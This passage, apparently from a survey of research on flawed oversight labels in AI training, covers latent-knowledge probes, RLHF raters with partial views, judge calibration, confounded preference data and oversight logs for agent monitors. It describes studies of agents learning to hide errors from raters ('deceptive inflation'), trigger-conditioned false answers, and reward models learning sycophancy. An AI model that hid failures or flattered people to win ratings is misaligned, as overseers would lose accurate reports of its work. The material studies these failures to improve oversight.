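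Researchers have looked for training methods that would favor the translator. ARC considered penalizing reporters that take a long time to compute their answers, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This would fail if simulating a person took little computation, though ARC found it more promising than penalizing complexity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model on judgments from overseers of varying quality, tells the model how good each overseer is, and then asks for the answers of an ideal evaluator. The method relies on the model extending the pattern correctly beyond the best overseer in its training data.

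In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem using causal influence diagrams that relate an agent's training environment to its internal picture of the world. They describe giving the answers humans would judge true as a "natural, but undesirable" way for a model to generalize.

### Models trained to give false answers

Experiments can show whether a model that has learned to reproduce mistakes still represents the right answer internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the arithmetic task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would approve 21 + 32 = 63. They trained eight language models on each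 of 12 such tasks, producing 96 models.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's questions only. For those questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two differ on Bob's questions, so testing a probe there shows which one it learned. Probes on the networks' middle layers mostly matched the correct answer there.

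The best method recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between probes that followed Bob's errors and probes that followed the truth. It recovered 75% when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, which is closer to ARC's problem. Another technique, which detects unusual internal activity, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

Methods that need no labels have done less well. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a probe that searches for an internal signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the UnifiedQA model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Mallen and colleagues found that the same type of probe recovered only 54% of the gap when it moved from Alice's easy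 questions to Bob's hard ones, and 15% when they trained it on all the examples together.

These results are encouraging because they show that a model can output mistakes while keeping the information needed to correct them. But the experimenters had taught each model the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and Bob's errors followed simple rules. A model trained on real ratings may never have learned about a fault that every rater misses. Its prompts also wouldn't contain a name that marks the unreliable labels, so a developer would have to find trustworthy cases for training the probe.

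### Raters who see only part of what happened

Careful raters also make systematic mistakes if they can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare an agent's attempts at a task. The agent goes through a sequence of states *s*, but the rater sees only a record *o*, such as a log file. The rater's belief function, B(*s* | *o*), gives the probability the rater assigns to each sequence after seeing the record.

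If G(*s*) is the true value of a sequence, its value in the eyes of the rater is the average over everything the rater thinks might have happened:

G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | *o*) G(*s′*), summed over all sequences *s′*, where *o* is the record that *s* produces

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between two records according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these believed values as the scores. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, ordinary training then favors the behavior with the highest average G_obs (J_obs) rather than the highest average G (J), which the developer wanted.

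In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and subtracts 6 points instead of 5, because the user dislikes hidden failures. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

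If a log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there (a total of 1) or hidden a failure (a total of −5). The rater considers these equally likely and so values the log at the average, −2.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (J) | Value to the rater (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

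With errors hidden, half of the attempts succeed and are each worth 11 in total. The other half are each worth −5 but look like −2 to the rater, which accounts for the average overestimate of 1.5 points. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, although this is worse for the user than leaving them visible. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", which they define as an agent's behavior looking better than some reference behavior and also leading raters to overestimate it more. The definition does not require any intention to deceive.

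More suspicious raters would prevent this. In the example, training favors visible errors once raters believe the probability that such a log hides a failure is above 5/6. If the agent always tried CUDA with errors hidden, every log of this kind would hide a failure, and a rater who knew that would give the behavior its true value of 3.0. The paper shows that, in general, the discrepancy disappears when the rater is perfectly rational and knows exactly how the agent behaves, though it calls that case unrealistic.

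But suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, and raters think it 90% likely that a log without a CUDA message conceals a failure. The best choice is now to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1.0, but raters value it at −4.4. They correctly value an attempt with visible errors at −2.5, and they value one with hidden errors at −2.9. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because visible errors show that it concealed nothing. The paper calls this "overjustification". The agent gets raters to underestimate it less, but lowers the true value of what it does.

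Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong in their setting, provided that each state always produces the same record. The trained agent must show at least one of them if the behavior that training favors is not truly the best and the best behavior does not look best to the raters.

The researchers also tested a repair, which gives the training algorithm the rater's belief function so it can account for what the rater could not see. In four small simulations where ordinary training had gone wrong, the repair led to the best behavior in three and failed in the case in the table above. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so the algorithm cannot learn from the ratings that the user values the two differently. The researchers attribute one of the three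 successes to luck, since their theory predicted a similar ambiguity there. Using the repair in practice would also require knowing what real raters believe about things they can't see.

### What a sample of measured outcomes adds

A developer who can measure some outcomes doesn't need to know the raters' beliefs. Suppose a judge, human or automated, scores all *N* answers, and the developer picks *n* of them at random and finds out what is actually true. If *f* is the judge's score and *Y* is the outcome, the estimated average outcome is:

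estimate = (average of *f* over all *N* answers) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* checked answers)

For example, a judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 0.80. The developer tests a random sample of 400. The judge's average for these is also 0.80, but only 71% are correct. The judge's scores are therefore too high by an average of 0.80 − 0.71 = 0.09, so the estimated share of correct answers among all 10,000 is 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71.

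In this case the estimate is the same as the plain average of the 400 outcomes. But a random sample may happen to contain slightly easier or harder answers than the whole set, and the judge's scores can help correct for that. If the judge's average for the same 400 had been 0.82, that would suggest they were a little better than usual, and the estimate would be 0.80 + (0.71 − 0.82) = 0.69.

The judge also makes the estimate more precise. With 400 correct-or-incorrect outcomes alone, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin falls to about 3 points. A judge whose scores were unrelated to the outcomes would not improve the precision.

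An analyst who used only the judge's scores would report a much smaller margin of error, because the judge scored 10,000 answers. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.35, the margin would be about 0.007 on either side of 0.80, and the true figure of 0.71 would be far outside it. More scores from the same judge would narrow the interval around 0.80 without moving it closer to 0.71.

The checked answers have to be a random sample, or at least the developer has to know each answer's chance of selection. If reviewers choose the answers that worry them, they will probably find more faults than are typical, and the correction will be too large. The correction is also only an average, so it shows that the judge is too generous by 9 points overall but not which answers deserve a lower score.

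Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed a fuller version of this approach for comparing language models. They fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into predicted outcomes and never falls as the score rises. The curve can also account for response length, because automated judges often favor long responses. They then apply the curve to fresh responses from each model and include the curve's uncertainty in the margin of error.

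They tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using five versions of a language-model system. With expensive labels for only 5% of the data, it ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of full labeling. Its average accuracy across all the settings they tried was 94%. The 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. With calibration, they contained it about 95% of the time.

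The researchers also tried to save effort by reusing old responses, giving more weight to those a new system would likely have written. This ranked pairs correctly only 38% of the time, or 47% with a refinement, no better than guessing. The old system had rarely written responses typical of the new ones.

The expensive labels in this study came from GPT-5, another language model. The results therefore show that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either can detect what is true. If both judges missed the same fault, calibration would not correct the error.

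### Questions with known answers

Developers can also test raters by mixing in questions whose answers the developers already know, which survey researchers call golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have clear answers and look like the ordinary questions. A thoughtful rater may fail a question whose answer is debatable, and a careless rater can spot one that looks unusual and pay attention only to it.

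Their experiment tested two kinds of check on 90 paid raters. One was an ordinary comparison with a clear answer, and the other was an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, the researchers compared how accurately raters who passed every check and raters who failed at least one answered the remaining questions. The difference was larger with the ordinary comparisons, so these were better at identifying careful raters.

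Raters who know about the checks may adjust their effort, however. Suppose they earn a bonus for passing. As the number of golden questions grows, a diligent rater becomes almost certain to pass and can relax a little without much risk. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance in who passes therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for *n* golden questions, while it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the variance by a little more than half.

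Golden questions can reveal mistakes that raters share, but only if the answers come from a source other than raters' opinions. Liu and colleagues chose the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. This works well for finding careless raters, because on most of the datasets they examined, the model agreed with human choices on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. But the reward model learned from human choices. If the raters it learned from all approved programs that crash on 29 February, it will confidently rate those programs as good, and only a rater who notices the bug will fail the check. A developer who wants to find shared mistakes could instead plant a bug in a working program, or use programs that have already failed in practice. ARC's proposal to have the vault's operator supply the labels uses the same idea, since the operator knows about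 the tampering.

### Outcomes that are hard to get, and models that change

Both methods depend on knowing some outcomes. A developer can run a program in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether medical advice was good, and an expert may need days to check a long proof. Random samples can also miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 400 has about a 67% chance of containing none. Developers can plant faults to get more examples, but raters may find planted faults easier or harder to spot than real ones.

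The judge's errors also change when the model does. Suppose the developer in the earlier example trains the model further, using the judge's score as the reward, and the average score rises from 0.80 to 0.90. With the old correction of −0.09, the estimate would be 0.81. But the model may have raised its score partly by learning to write confident answers whose faults the judge misses, and the true figure might have fallen to 0.65. The developer can't detect this from the original 400 outcomes, because they come from answers the model no longer gives.

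Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the calibration on a small new sample for every system. If the average error after calibration is close to zero, the developer can keep the existing calibration curve. Otherwise the developer should fit a new one or stop reporting absolute scores for that system. In their experiment, a calibration fitted to one system worked for three others but failed for the fifth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful. Its true scores averaged 0.31 below the calibrated predictions.

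With only 50 checked answers and the same spread of errors as before, the margin is about 8 points, so a 5-point change could easily go unnoticed. Errors can also cancel out. A judge that has become too generous toward medical answers and too harsh toward poems may pass on average, so a developer who cares about medical answers has to sample them separately.

Sometimes there is no outcome to sample, as with a theft from ARC's vault that no person could detect, or an action that a reviewer blocked.

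## Raters whose purposes shape both the prompt and the label

An accurate preference label can still mislead a reward model if the rater also chose the prompt. Developers often collect preference data this way. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes PRISM, a public dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries who held their own conversations with language models and rated the replies. Data like these cover questions that people care about. But people with different purposes tend to ask different questions, so a reward model may attribute a preference to the question when it belongs to the person asking.

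### Experts who ask about niche topics

Some invented numbers can illustrate Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts. Suppose 500 experts and 500 other people each write one prompt and choose between a reply full of jargon and a plain one. Experts choose the jargon 80% of the time and the others 30%, whatever the topic. But 80% of the experts ask about niche topics, compared with 10% of the others.

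| Topic | Prompts from experts | Prompts from others | Jargon chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 400 | 50 | 335 of 450 (74%) |
| Everyday | 100 | 450 | 215 of 550 (39%) |

A reward model trained on these choices will learn to favor jargon on niche topics, although the topic did not affect anyone's choice. A patient newly diagnosed with a rare disease who asks about it will then get the kind of reply that 70% of non-experts reject.

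If the developer had handed out the prompts at random, raters would have chosen the jargon 55% of the time on both topics. Random assignment would have removed the confounding, but the two groups would still have disagreed, and the 55% average would not have matched either group's preference. A developer who wants to serve both groups has to estimate their preferences separately.

### What a reward model has to assume

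Kobalczyk and van der Schaar express this using potential outcomes, which statisticians use to study treatments. A patient has one outcome with a drug and another without it, and the records contain only one of the two. Similarly, a rater has a potential choice for every prompt *x* and pair of responses *a* and *b*. This choice, L(*x*; *a*, *b*), is 1 if the rater would prefer *a* and 0 if the rater would prefer *b*. The data contain only the choices for comparisons the rater saw, but the developer wants the average of L(*x*; *a*, *b*) for any comparison.

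Three assumptions are enough to get from one to the other:

- *Consistency.* The recorded label is the rater's potential choice for the comparison on the screen. This could fail if the choice also depended on something else, such as replies the rater had seen earlier.
- *Unconfoundedness.* The potential choices are statistically independent of which comparison the rater received. This fails in the example, because people who receive niche comparisons like jargon more than other people do.
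- *Overlap.* Every comparison had some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions, the average potential choice equals the average recorded choice:

E[L(*x*; *a*, *b*)] = E[L | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*, *B* = *b*]

If the raters' purpose *C* affects both the prompts and the choices, the developer can make the same argument separately for each purpose. Unconfoundedness then has to hold only among raters with the same purpose. But overlap becomes harder to satisfy, because raters with any given purpose must have some chance of receiving every comparison.

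No dataset contains every possible text, so a reward model has to generalize from features such as accuracy, tone and length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore also assume that some set of features captures everything about the text that affects the rater's choice. Overlap then applies to combinations of features, some of which are rare. For example, complete answers are seldom short, and replies about work are seldom informal.

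### When two good qualities rise together

Their first experiment shows what happens when combinations are rare. It used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. The researchers generated the preference labels with a formula that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated, and trained reward models on the text and labels alone.

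| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the shifted data, one response was always more truthful and the other better at following instructions. We can tell how much each quality counts only from such conflicts, because a response that is better on both is preferred whatever the weights are. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the share of comparisons with a conflict is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the two qualities. The share is 50% at a correlation of 0 and about 14% at 0.9. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63, which would give about 28%.

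A developer who tested only on similar data would have seen accuracy fall by less than two points. One formula produced all the labels, so nobody's purpose played a part in this experiment. The loss came entirely from weak overlap. It should disappear with unlimited data, because some conflicts remained even at 0.9.

### Helpful raters and harmless raters

The second experiment added raters' purposes, using HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues that Anthropic collected in two parts. In one part, people asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful reply, and the dataset records the less harmful one as preferred. The aims of helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for instance when someone asks how to hack a phone. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels estimating how raters would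 have judged the replies in each part under the other aim.

With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary ρ, which in this experiment is the probability that a rater's purpose matches the type of prompt. At ρ = 1, as in the original data, helpfulness raters judge only requests for help, and harmlessness raters judge only attempts to provoke harm. At ρ = 0.5, purpose and prompt type are unrelated.

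They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons each and told every model the rater's purpose:

- The *base* model receives the purpose as one more input alongside the text.
- The *multihead* model first condenses the text into a list of numbers, without using the purpose. Two separate output layers, one for each purpose, then turn those numbers into a score.
- The *adversarial* model adds a second network that tries to guess the purpose from the condensed text. Training rewards the main network for making this guess fail.

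The adversarial model's training objective is L_reward − λL_adv. L_reward is the usual penalty for predicting the raters' choices badly, L_adv is the second network's error in guessing the purpose, and λ sets how much that error counts. Training adjusts the main network to minimize the whole expression, which favors a large L_adv, and adjusts the second network to minimize L_adv. The aim is to discard information about the type of prompt and keep whatever else predicts the choice.

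| Model | Mismatched cases, ρ = 1 | Mismatched, ρ = 0.9 | Mismatched, ρ = 0.5 | Matched cases, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.9% | 55.9% | 60.0% | 64.1% |
| Multihead | 53.8% | 56.3% | 62.9% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial | 53.5% | 58.9% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

At ρ = 1, all three models were just under 55% accurate on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. No helpfulness rater in the training data had judged a reply about hacking a phone, so any prediction of that judgment fits the data equally well. Neither a different architecture nor more data of the same kind could fix this. The adversarial penalty could not help either, because purpose and prompt type were the same variable in these data.

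With only a tenth of the comparisons mismatched (ρ = 0.9), the adversarial model had already made more than half of its total improvement. A developer could get this mix by reassigning a fifth of the prompts at random, since about half of those would still match their new rater's purpose.

These results depend on the synthetic labels being a fair guide to what real raters would have chosen. The experiment also gave the models each rater's purpose, which developers usually don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or showing them responses that differ in only one respect.

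### Statistical repairs

If the data do record the purpose, a developer can adjust for it. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. Their adjustment averages over the recorded purpose or context *u*, using how common each value is overall instead of how common it is for a particular prompt:

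P(L | do(*x*, *a*, *b*)) = Σ P(L | *x*, *a*, *b*, *u*) P(*u*), summed over all *u*

For niche topics in the invented example, this gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, the figure random assignment would have produced.

Le and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where *u* is the rater's task, and on comparisons from Reddit, where *u* is the forum. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, the share of held-out comparisons ranked correctly rose from 58.6% to 64.5% on Reddit and from 60.2% to 62.9% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, however, an automated judge preferred the model's replies slightly less often than those from ordinary DPO.

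The method assumes that the records include every factor that affects both the prompts and the choices. It also needs overlap, which the original HH-RLHF data lack. The published algorithm attaches different values of *u* to each comparison but keeps the original label, which in effect assumes that a rater with the other purpose would have made the same choice. The held-out comparisons came from the same sources as the training data, so better accuracy on them does not show that the method removed any confounding.

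Another approach needs no record of the purpose, but the developer has to name a feature that should not matter, such as length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group responses by that feature and penalize the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. They tested this on questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but sounds unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of the training comparisons and to the start of the rejected response in the other 20%.

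They then used each reward model to train a language model and sampled 50 replies to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.67% of the questions. Adding the penalty lowered that share to 62.64%, and applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 19.78%.

The separate version did worse in a test on film reviews, where it cut the accuracy of judging whether reviews that mentioned music were positive from 74% to 56%. Independence is also weaker than the condition Wang and colleagues want, which is that changing the feature alone would never change the score. A reward model could score long answers higher on history and short answers higher on programming, and still give long and short answers the same distribution of scores overall.

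In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate the relevant and irrelevant parts of a text before training the reward model. They assume that two sets of hidden factors generate the text, and that only one set depends on the unwanted feature. They prove that the other set can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the unwanted feature has a rich enough influence on the set that depends on it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) contains a similar theorem.

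Ng and colleagues train a network to compress and reconstruct the text, and give the reward model only the part of the compressed text unrelated to the unwanted feature. They repeated the "Yes, you are right." test while varying how often the phrase accompanied the preferred answer. In the worst case, their model ranked 63% of comparisons correctly, against 54% with Wang and colleagues' penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model. Random scores got 49%, so the method helps, but the model is still weak.

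The paper also proves a version for cases where nobody can name the unwanted feature. This version compares many raters and keeps the factors that influence all of them. It requires that no irrelevant factor influences every rater, because such a factor would be indistinguishable from a relevant one. The paper's text experiments did not test this version.

Raters can also say why they made a choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot learning to pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red in training, the choices alone don't reveal whether size or color matters, but the reason "because it is larger" does.

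The ReCouPLe method turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers the model uses to represent the robot's behavior. It splits each representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part explain the choice and, in the stricter version, pushes the second part to contribute equally to both options.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation with cubes whose colors they swapped after training. An ordinary reward model's accuracy on the picking task fell from 98% to 54%. Training on two tasks in which different colors marked the larger cube raised accuracy after the swap to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was 78%.

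These reasons came from a program that knew the true rule. A human rater may not know why one reply seemed better, or may give a more respectable reason than the real one. Someone who chose a flattering reply might say it was clearer, and ReCouPLe would then associate the flattery with clarity.

### Automated judges with a family connection

Similar confounding can arise when the rater is an AI system. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text from a large model, then use a large model to judge the student. If the same model does both, its tendencies shape both the training text and the verdict. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after the resulting inflation of the student's scores. The term also covers cases where one large model was trained from the other or both belong to the same family.

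Three large models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) answered 30,000 prompts, and a copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, was trained on each set of answers as that large model's student. The large models then judged the students against each other. For a pair of judges, the leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 40%, the score would be (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

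Averaged over two benchmarks, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it dropped to 5.2% when the models supplied preferences between responses instead of writing the training answers.

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a reply 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up distinctive habits. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

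*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favor models from their own family when neither model was trained on the other's output. Controlling for the probability each judge assigned to the text reduced the estimated family advantage from 0.299 to 0.116, which suggests that judges mainly favor writing that resembles their own.

Leakage scores measure disagreement between judges, so they can't show which judge is right. Two judges with the same bias would score near zero. Li and colleagues therefore also checked a judge against human choices in comparisons that included a student of GPT-4. The judge's mistakes favored the student by 17.8 percentage points, and a correction based on a separate set of examples reduced this to 7.3.

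### Accidental correlations and raters' own tastes

Researchers often use "spurious" for two different problems. Sometimes a feature only correlates with quality in the training data, as the color of the box did with its size, and a better analysis can recover what the raters wanted. Other times the raters reward the feature itself, as when they choose a reply because it flatters them, and even a perfect model of the raters would favor flattery.

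A developer can tell these apart by asking people to compare responses that differ only in the feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add one feature to replies, such as a list format or technical jargon, while keeping them otherwise much the same. For each feature, they collected human choices on 100 such pairs and compared them with the scores of four reward models.

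| Feature | How often raters in the training data chose the reply that had it, when only one did | How often reward models disagreed with people when only the feature differed |
|---|---|---|
| List format | 65.5% | About 15% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | Over 50% |

People seem to like lists for their own sake, and the reward models learned this correctly. The models also gave jargon higher scores, but this did not match people's choices once the researchers isolated jargon, so its slight advantage in the training data probably came from something else about those replies. The test was small, and the participants were not the original raters, so their tastes may differ. Pairs matched on length can separate the two explanations for long answers, and scoring responses without their prompts can reveal some scoring patterns that don't depend on the question.

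For jargon, the developer can add comparisons in which the reply with jargon loses to an equally good plain one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for all five features they studied, and the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But doing the same for lists teaches the model to reject something people like.

Wang and colleagues' penalty also treats a feature's influence the same way whether it came from an accident or from the raters' taste. Their causal diagram represents raters' bias as an arrow directly from the feature to the label, and the penalty suppresses the feature's influence in both cases. The developer has already overruled the raters by declaring that the feature should not matter. Comparing raters avoids that decision, but it fails if they all share the taste. They may well share it, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026)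 points out that raters who work under the same conditions can develop the same bias, which agreement checks will not remove.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example of openly overruling a rater. The rater, Google's language model Gemma, chose between responses by following the written principles that Anthropic uses for its model Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers then refitted the reward model so that undesirable behaviors could never receive a positive weight, regardless of Gemma's labels.

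A developer who overrules raters needs some other basis for the decision. If raters prefer a flattering reply that contains a false statement, the developer can appeal to the facts. But if they simply enjoy lists, no fact can prove them wrong, and the developer is replacing their taste with a written principle or the developer's own preference.

The correction can also create a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Its replies became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Length, confidence and quality are correlated, so when the penalty lowered the reward for long answers, training raised the score by increasing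 the model's confidence instead.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true value of every response. The difference appears only in what a model does after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included enough evidence to rule out either failure. They recommend optimizing at least two different models against the corrected reward, then checking whether the answers are right and how their length, confidence and sycophancy have changed.

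## Decisions that hide or change the outcome

Even a dataset of true outcomes can mislead a model if overseers' decisions changed those outcomes or determined which ones anyone could record.

### Asthma patients who looked safe

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem with one system, which produced readable rules. The system learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients with pneumonia.

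The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The rule was correct as a forecast of deaths under existing care. But the project's purpose was to use the forecasts to decide who needed a hospital bed. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

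The admission decision depends on P(death if sent home | *X*), the risk for a patient with record *X* if the hospital doesn't admit them. A model trained on the records estimates P(death | *X*), the risk under whatever care such patients received. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the difference, because those patients received the same kind of care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. Like the networks, it had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see that weight and change it. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks too, but feared that the networks had learned similar patterns nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women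 might also have looked safe to send home because they had received aggressive treatment.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an accurate and readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

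Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats asthma as irrelevant, which is still wrong. The records don't show how far to raise the risk, because few asthma patients went without intensive care. Randomly assigning care would show this, but they point out that it is usually unethical.

### Defendants whom judges kept in jail

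In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether they would have appeared if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used data on arrests in New York City to study how decisions can hide outcomes. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the analysis, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The other 26.4% were not released, so the data don't show whether they would have missed one.

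The gap affects disagreements between a model and a judge only when the model would have released someone the judge jailed, because the records can't show whether that person would have missed court. If the judge released someone the model would have jailed, the records do show whether that person missed court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, had the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. He could check the cases where a model was stricter than the loan officers, but not those where it was more generous.

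Kleinberg and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, a model could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The estimates would be too optimistic if judges had jailed people because of real warning signs missing from the records. For instance, judges see how a defendant behaves and dresses, which the model has no data on.

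The researchers found some evidence that these impressions do little to improve decisions. They trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide, then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. The model had no information from the courtroom, yet this method did much better than the real judges, so the judges' departures from their usual pattern seem to have been mostly noise. The main results also held when the researchers compared judges of differing strictness.

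That finding about New York judges may not apply to doctors, or to engineers who know the system an AI agent is working on. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling in such missing labels depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

### An oversight log where two kinds of action look alike

The same problems can occur together in an AI agent's log. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 type A actions, such as deleting folders, and 9,000 type B actions, such as editing files. If nobody intervened, 20% of the A actions and 1% of the B actions would cause harm. Overseers stop 95% of the A actions and none of the B actions.

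| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Stopped | 950 | 0 |
| Carried out | 50 | 9,000 |
| Harms in the log | 10 | 90 |
| Harms per attempted action | 1% | 1% |
| Harms per action carried out | 20% | 1% |

A developer who labels every stopped action "no harm" will train a monitor that rates A and B as equally safe. This is the same mistake as in the asthma case, because the intervention made A look safe. If the developer then stopped reviewing type A, total harms would rise from 100 to 290.

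Leaving out the stopped actions works only if the 50 remaining A actions resemble the 950 that the overseers stopped. In this example, 10 of the 50 caused harm, which matches the true rate of 20%. In practice the two groups probably differ, because overseers let through the actions that look safest, such as deleting an empty folder. If only one of the 50 had caused harm, the developer would estimate a rate of 2%, although the rate among the stopped actions would be about 21%.

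Without an assumption about the stopped actions, the log gives only a range for the harm rate. In the original example, at least 10 of the 1,000 type A actions were harmful. If every stopped action would also have caused harm, the total would be 960, so the true rate for type A could be anything from 1% to 96%. D'Amour explains that the width of such a range depends on the share of cases that people blocked but a proposed system would allow. A system that allowed every action in this log would disagree with the overseers on 950 of the 10,000 actions, or 9.5%, and its overall harm rate would be between 1% and 10.5%.

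A monitor trained on the log then affects what the next log contains. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) points out that decisions based on predictions can affect which data people collect next. If the new monitor wrongly allows type A, the resulting harms will expose the error, but nobody will see a harmless kind of action succeed if the monitor wrongly blocks it, so that error can persist through many rounds of training.

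### Weighting the users who respond

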